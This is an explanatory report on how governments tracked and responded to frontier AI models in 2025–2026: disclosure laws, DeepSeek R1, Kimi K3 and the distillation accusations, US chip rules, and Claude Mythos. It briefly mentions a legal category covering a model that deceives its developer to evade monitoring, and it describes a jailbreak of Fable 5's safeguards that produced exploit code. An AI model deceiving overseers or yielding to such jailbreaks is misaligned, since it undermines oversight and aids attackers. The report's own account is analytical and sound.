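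### What developers have to tell governments

No law forced OpenAI to warn the public on 7 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to covering an unreleased model like Astra. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

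The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that lawmakers included internal use because a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it. But the summaries are confidential, and one could arrive three months after a jump. The company has to publish its risk assessment only when it gives outsiders access to the model, and access for testing doesn't count. Under this law, OpenAI could have kept Astra secret from the public until 3 September.

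California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve injury, death or catastrophic damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted only under that category, if at all. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

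The European Union relies more on private reports to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which companies report directly to regulators. Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. This can happen well before release, but the trigger is the amount of computing, not the model's capabilities. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that a lab uses only internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

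The US federal government has better access to unreleased models than any of these laws provide, but that access depends on the companies' cooperation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often removed safeguards for the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five major American labs were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

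In June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before its release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gained no power to approve or block a launch. A lab may also have been using the model for months before the review window opens, and the window never opens for a model that isn't released.

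The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Britain had reason to worry about the second question. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that Washington had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, and then withdrew the request. If the report is right, the closest American ally could have lost early access to the most capable models because of an unpublished request.

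The US government has since become stricter about incidents. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, told companies they must report and fix security incidents involving their models, but it named no penalties. Ten days earlier, six companies had signed an accord with Trump committing them to audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary.

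A lab could make an advance large enough to change its rivals' plans without having any incidents, and most of these rules and agreements would give officials at best an indirect sign of it. In late October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would give US officials a better chance of noticing when an American lab's internal models start to speed up its research. To learn the same about a Chinese lab, they would still need intelligence or the lab's own announcement.

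## Washington's response to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

American officials learned of the two Chinese models that have alarmed them most from the companies that built them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Officials then had to work out how the companies had built the models so cheaply, whether that had involved breaking American rules, and how to respond.

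### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Most people had never heard of DeepSeek when it published R1's weights. Nvidia then lost more value in one day than any other company in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more Nvidia chips, and a $6 million rival to OpenAI's o1 seemed to disprove this. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described R1 as AI's Sputnik moment.

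The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general model that the company later trained further to make R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers only V3's final training run. It excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as the report states, as well as salaries, the price of buying the chips and the extra training that produced R1. The comparable figure is the cost of one training run at an American lab, and 80,000 Hours says American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train their models. DeepSeek probably did work several times more cheaply, but the saving was much smaller than a comparison with an American lab's whole budget would suggest.

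DeepSeek published the V3 report in late December 2024, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Much of the evidence was already online, so if American officials had too little warning of R1, a shortage of secret intelligence can't fully explain it.

American labs also suspected DeepSeek of distillation. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* lists it with Alibaba and MiniMax among the companies that OpenAI or Anthropic have accused. If the accusation is right, the $6 million also leaves out what someone else paid to develop the model whose answers DeepSeek used.

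R1 affected the debate over export controls more than the controls themselves. The Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip sales on 13 January 2025 (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025), a week before R1 came out. The Trump administration dropped those limits, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a few months later without replacing them. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In January 2026 it approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

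Huang and many others said R1 proved that the controls had failed. 80,000 Hours replies that the controls work where governments enforce them. For example, after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The chip shortage probably pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, but even an efficient lab would do better with more chips.

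The government came closest to punishing DeepSeek itself in June 2026, 17 months after R1. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on it need a licence to buy goods covered by US export rules, which officials normally refuse. The administration held off on listing the firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

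After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, R1 looked less like the start of a Chinese lead. V4 was about eight months behind the best American models in CAISI's tests and affected the markets less than R1 had. It was very cheap, though, and could run on Huawei's chips.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot's much larger model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind comparisons on Arena, developers preferred its work on the visible parts of websites to that of every leading American model. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

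Many American AI leaders had expected a Chinese model this good, but not so soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it would take another six months. In June Elon Musk predicted one for early 2027, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) replied that it "won't take that long".

The day after the launch, shares in TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7 per cent, even though the company had reported a 77 per cent jump in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, which investors often treat as a bet on OpenAI, fell 9 per cent. Nvidia was down only 1.2 per cent by early afternoon in New York. Gordon notes that a sell-off in chip shares was already under way, so K3 can't explain all of these falls. Z.ai fell the furthest, by almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong. Investors who thought only that China was overtaking the United States would have had little reason to sell shares in a Chinese lab,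 so some sellers were probably worried about cheaper competition.

K3 soon did less well in the American and British governments' hacking tests, scoring far below the best American models. But the political argument had started before those results came out. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that many in Washington were asking how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

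David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, blamed regulation. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. K3 is weak evidence for this view, because the push for approvals was recent and can hardly have slowed the American models that K3 nearly matched.

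### The accusation of 22 July

Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to CyberScoop, he claimed that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" to do this, which switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

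Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), Kratsios considered this a breach of export rules, while Huang disagreed with the administration's approach and wanted America to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it.

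The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to the trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, confirmed that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American chips. But an official told Schwartz that talks about blacklisting Moonshot were still preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

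Kratsios objected to secretly copying a competitor's model without permission, but the administration took care not to condemn open models or distillation in general. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he says legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The two claims about chips are legally different. Since October 2023, American rules had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China, so acquiring GB300 servers would have been a fairly clear breach. Renting time on someone else's chips in Thailand was less clear, because BIS had earlier advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, as described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).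 BIS now holds that its 2023 rule barred such rentals all along, which is likely to surprise many companies in China and South-East Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### The evidence on distillation

Kratsios wrote that the government had information about the distillation, but researchers objected that officials had given no evidence for it. Some called the accusation "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Without account records or samples of the copied answers, outsiders couldn't check it.

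Anthropic had published more detail in February 2026, when it accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account would make each account look more like an ordinary customer's. But the accusation came four months before Anthropic released Fable, so it can support only a claim that Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models.

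In September Anthropic raised its count of suspicious exchanges to nearly 200 million and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If that total includes the 151 million it had blamed on Alibaba, the other developers account for fewer than 50 million. OpenAI separately said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

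Moonshot replied in July, telling China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X, writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian's dates omit Fable's first release. Fortune (2026) says Anthropic released it in June, and it then went off sale until 1 July. Someone determined to distill Fable could therefore have had some access before July, though at most about six weeks passed between its first release and K3's launch.

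Either period is too short for K3 to have gained all its abilities from Fable. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power. But developers mostly use distilled answers in post-training, which comes later and can be much quicker. They can also collect the answers quickly. Alibaba's 151 million messages in three months average about 1.7 million a day, a rate that would give a lab 25 million in 15 days, more than Anthropic's entire February count. There is no public evidence that Moonshot worked at that speed. The 15-day objection rules out K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but Moonshot could still have used Fable to improve K3 in its last weeks of training.

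Moonshot's claim about architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, because a lab can improve its architecture and distil a rival's model at the same time. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. He may be right, but Arena's preference votes measure the quality of a model's answers and can't show how its developer trained it.

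The best public support for the general accusation came in late November, when a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American defences against distillation had slowed Moonshot down. The source said Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI was harder to get. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carried the report, says Moonshot didn't immediately respond. The report relies on one anonymous source, but it fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had said. Moonshot probably did distil American models, but it remains unproven whether Fable was one of them and how much it contributed to K3.

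Even proof of distillation wouldn't settle whether it was theft. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist of American intellectual property. Shen's experts answered that nobody owns a copyright in a model's output. Distillation can still break the terms of service a customer accepts, but a breach of contract is less serious than theft and gives a government less reason to intervene.

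Most parties to this dispute stood to gain or lose money. K3 cost less than a third as much as Fable per output token, and Axios pointed out that it threatened American labs' pricing and valuations. Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong at an expected valuation of about $50 billion, so it had good reason to present K3 as its own invention. Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Shen's report appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, has invested in Moonshot and also faces distillation accusations.

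### The chip rules of November 2026

The administration's next big restriction on Chinese labs came four months after the accusation, when BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November. The rule took effect four days later. Its immediate trigger seems to have been a scandal at Nvidia.

Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman. She used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and that US officials suspect of diverting other chips to China. Nvidia soon reinstated him. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, two years before K3.

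The idea for the rule was also older than K3. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS clear power over such rentals, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but the administration went ahead without one. The rule and its explanations run to 132 pages, so officials had probably prepared much of it before the scandal made it urgent.

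BIS described the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The Treasury's role is the clearest link to K3, because Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened K3's developer, Moonshot, in July, but it doesn't show that K3 caused the rule. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. In June his administration had avoided this kind of friction with Beijing.

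The rule requires a company to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

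A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between data centres or renting through a middleman. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips a data centre already has, if the owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer above the limit. Chip suppliers have to keep records of how data centres check their customers. Operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case.

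80,000 Hours describes the kind of arrangement the rule targets. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried the training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. At the common eight chips per server, they would have had about 2,400 chips, well above the new limit if the chips were as powerful as H100s.

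BIS also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. It formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.

### What the rules may do to Chinese labs

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Companies vary widely in how much they depend on remote access. The forecasts below come from VOA, Hindustan Times and the Reuters report in The Business Times.

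| Company | Sources of computing power | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents it, preferably overseas | A year or more between major models instead of six months, if it loses all overseas access; Kimi K4 around mid-2027 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Working with Huawei on domestic systems | GLM-5.5 moves from November 2026 to early 2027 or later |
| Tencent | Believed to have a large stock of Nvidia chips | Slower training and later updates of its Hunyuan models |
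| Alibaba | Overseas centres, a stock of Nvidia chips and its own chips | More training on its own chips; a shortage that could worsen over two years |

Some of these delays have other causes. Zhipu had planned GLM-5.5 for November, and one of Reuters' sources said better defences against distillation had already held it up. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, so it can explain the later forecast better than it can explain the missed date. Moonshot's estimate is a worst case, because BIS could still license some of the company's rentals.

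Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, expects the distillation defences to have an effect first, because they interfere with post-training, which labs use to update existing models. He expects limits on rented computing to do more damage to pretraining, and so to the next generation of models. If he is right, the full effect of the November rule won't be visible until labs release the models whose training was due to start this winter.

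Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe, and a Chinese consultancy thinks middlemen could lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan. The limit applies in those places too, so large deals would need a licence or have to be concealed. China could also let in some of the H200s that traders reportedly hold in Hong Kong. The small labs are most at risk if these workarounds fail, because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investment.

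Over several years, the restrictions could help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. UBS, a bank, thinks they could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That forecast measures market share, not how much computing power China will have. Huawei depends on a chip factory with limited capacity, and only a fifth of the fast memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes for AI chips is usable. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the best American ones in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

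### Whether sanctions followed

In late November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliated companies by adding them to the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that the department had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods that use American technology. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap probably matters only for weaker ones.

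Bessent does not seem to have imposed sanctions on Moonshot, nor does the Commerce Department seem to have blacklisted it. There was no public sign of either by early December. Reuters and VOA both examined the company's troubles at length around that time and mentioned only the general chip rule and the defences against distillation. They would very likely have mentioned sanctions on Moonshot itself.

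Blacklisting Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but it wouldn't stop Americans from using K3. Treasury sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with the company. Even then, copies of the weights would remain on other people's computers. Semafor's technology editor argues that you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead.

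## Beijing's and other governments' response to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. China was now the one assessing a rival's model, and it had much less to examine than the Americans had with R1 and Kimi K3, because Anthropic kept the weights private and didn't plan to sell the model to the public.

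### The announcement and who got access

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

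Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to use the model for defence before anyone else had one like it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could search their own software for flaws. It offered up to $100 million worth of free use. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members. In October Anthropic opened its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks.

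The repairs also protect people who never had access, since a fix to Linux makes Chinese companies that run it safer. But the partners learn of each flaw first, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that they were finding flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about a growing stock of flaws that American companies knew about and Chinese companies didn't. Anthropic had also disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and written that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

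Beijing could not buy access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing US national security, and it chose the Glasswing members itself. Many Chinese programmers use Claude even though it is officially unavailable in China, but Mythos Preview was not on sale to ordinary customers anywhere. Chinese testers had neither the weights nor an account, so they could not run it.

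### What outsiders could check

They could still check some of the results. Once maintainers had repaired a flaw, anyone could look at the old code and confirm that it had been there. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but changing a single letter changes the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed on 7 April. These checks don't show how much help the model had or how often it failed.

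The main outside evidence on Mythos Preview came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, notes that the institute had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier ones because it had been testing hacking skills since 2023. The institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 later completed in one of ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

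Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. In May, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. As with Kimi K3, the simulations couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected network.

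These results make Mythos a capability jump even for observers who had followed the field closely. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond the faster trend, though the institute couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single leap. Beijing might distrust an institute that belongs to an American ally, but the institute had reported Mythos's failures as well as its successes.

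### The first Chinese reactions

Few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated some of the first reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. This is perhaps surprising, since some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI" because Amodei supports export controls. But Chinese programmers already liked Anthropic's coding tool, so they had their own reasons to expect its next model to be good.

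The technology site GeekPark published an article defending Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos. Its pseudonymous author argued that publicising the threat would push defenders to act, while releasing the model could set off a chain of attacks. The author called the decision a high-stakes bet and thought nobody yet knew whether it was right.

Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, was more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. It asked why Amodei would sell such a model openly when "collecting protection money makes money too". In its satirical version of the announcement, Anthropic warns that evil nations will soon have the same ability, then ranks its customers for protection by how much they pay and how well their values match its own. The satire omits the $100 million of free use, but Anthropic did plan to charge once that ran out, and it does decide who gets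 access.

Founder Park also questioned the common expectation that Chinese labs would soon catch up. It argued that if the leading labs stop selling their best models, other labs can't distil them and will find it harder to learn how those models solve problems. Anthropic weakened this argument two months later when it released Fable 5, a version of its next Mythos model with strong safeguards, to the general public. The argument still applies to anything a lab keeps entirely in-house.

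Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, thought Anthropic was motivated by both real concern about safety and commercial strategy. It thought the company was showing, ahead of a possible stock-market listing, that it could charge more for a stronger model.

These writers cover technology for a living, and none of them was speaking for the government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) adds that unnamed people in China were calling Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek". They presumably meant that Mythos had made the Chinese realize the American lead was larger than they thought, just as DeepSeek's R1 had made Americans realize it was smaller.

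### Washington's ban on foreign use of Fable 5

The US government was the first to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The two shared the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

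Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the US order unprecedented. Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed ten days earlier, gave officials no power to block a launch, but they could use export law to withdraw a model already on sale.

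Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter hadn't explained the security concern and that the evidence so far had been verbal. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

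Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, a Chinese model could have given foreigners everything the ban denied them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

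The order also didn't fit the stated danger very well, because it applied only to foreigners and an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as easily. Politics may have played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But that dispute can't be the whole explanation. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

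On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July.

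Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also rejected more harmless requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Officials usually speak of approving products that need a licence, and Fable 5 hadn't needed one when it went on sale.

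The ban left Anthropic's American customers without access for almost three weeks. It also helped a competitor, Zhipu. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best available model for web development in Arena's ranking while Fable was off the market.

### Allies, companies and banks

On 22 June, while the ban was in force, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies' leaders wrote that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both hacking and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

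The agencies named no model or company, and CyberScoop noted that they didn't specifically cite classified sources for their forecast. Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. Readers had to rely largely on the agencies' authority for the timing, though UK AISI's published tests support the general claim.

The agencies advised company boards to take unnecessary systems offline, fix flaws faster, deal with outdated software and practise responding to a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. They also urged defenders to use AI because attackers were already doing so. At the time, Washington was barring citizens of the other four countries from Anthropic's two strongest models, which limited how well they could follow that advice, though they could still use older Claude models.

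Allies' access to Mythos 5 depended on the US government even after the ban. At the end of June, only American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over Glasswing's international partners. Britain was better placed than most allies because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview early and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

Some foreign companies offered alternatives. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, launched Fugu Ultra, a system that passes work between publicly available models. Sakana claims it can match Mythos and advertised it as free of the risk of export controls. But the system relies partly on American models, so it would presumably get worse if Washington restricted several of them at once. Domyn, in Milan, announced an open model for all 24 official EU languages. Domyn also depends on an American company, since it built its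 supercomputer with Nvidia.

Banks had particular reason to worry, since criminals and hostile states already target them. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. In May, it warned clients in a report that companies in finance and other important industries would face more danger once China had comparable models. A bank outside Glasswing could act on the warning by fixing known flaws faster, but it couldn't use Mythos to look for unknown ones.

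### Beijing's private concerns in August

The fullest account of the Chinese government's view is a Bloomberg article from early August, which also ran in The Business Times as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing feared the United States could use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. The officials weren't preparing immediate action against American AI companies, but were drawing up responses in case Washington acted against Chinese ones. The options included sanctions and adding American companies to one of China's restricted-entity lists.

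The evidence for this is thin. Bloomberg didn't name its sources or say how many it had. The Foreign Ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to other authorities, and the Commerce Ministry didn't reply. Articles in other outlets, including *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), repeated the story, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. The timing also calls for some caution, because Xi was due to meet Trump in September and a leak that China would retaliate only if provoked was a convenient message for Beijing to send.

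Public sources support parts of the account. In late July, the Commerce Ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures" if Washington carried out its threats over Kimi K3. By the end of August, Beijing was openly rebuking Anthropic while setting terms for AI talks with the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, spoke to Bloomberg by name, but he was worried about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with their government, which is a different danger from an attack with Mythos.

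Chinese sanctions on Anthropic would do little immediate harm because the company doesn't operate in China. Beijing has stronger options, such as export controls. In June it placed these on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and other Chinese firms to a list of companies that it says support China's military.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of AI with powerful hacking abilities and requiring licences to export frontier models, as Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The ban would cover the kind of system that Chinese officials had reportedly complained of being denied. Mythos is unlikely to be the main reason for the draft, which also covers solar cells and gene therapies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters must already register any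 transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries consider comments on the draft.

ChinaTalk expects China to set up its own version of Glasswing when a Chinese lab matches Mythos. The state would run it, and ministries and large state-owned companies would get access first.

### Beijing's reply to Amodei

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slowing AI development worldwide. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger". Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic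 CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

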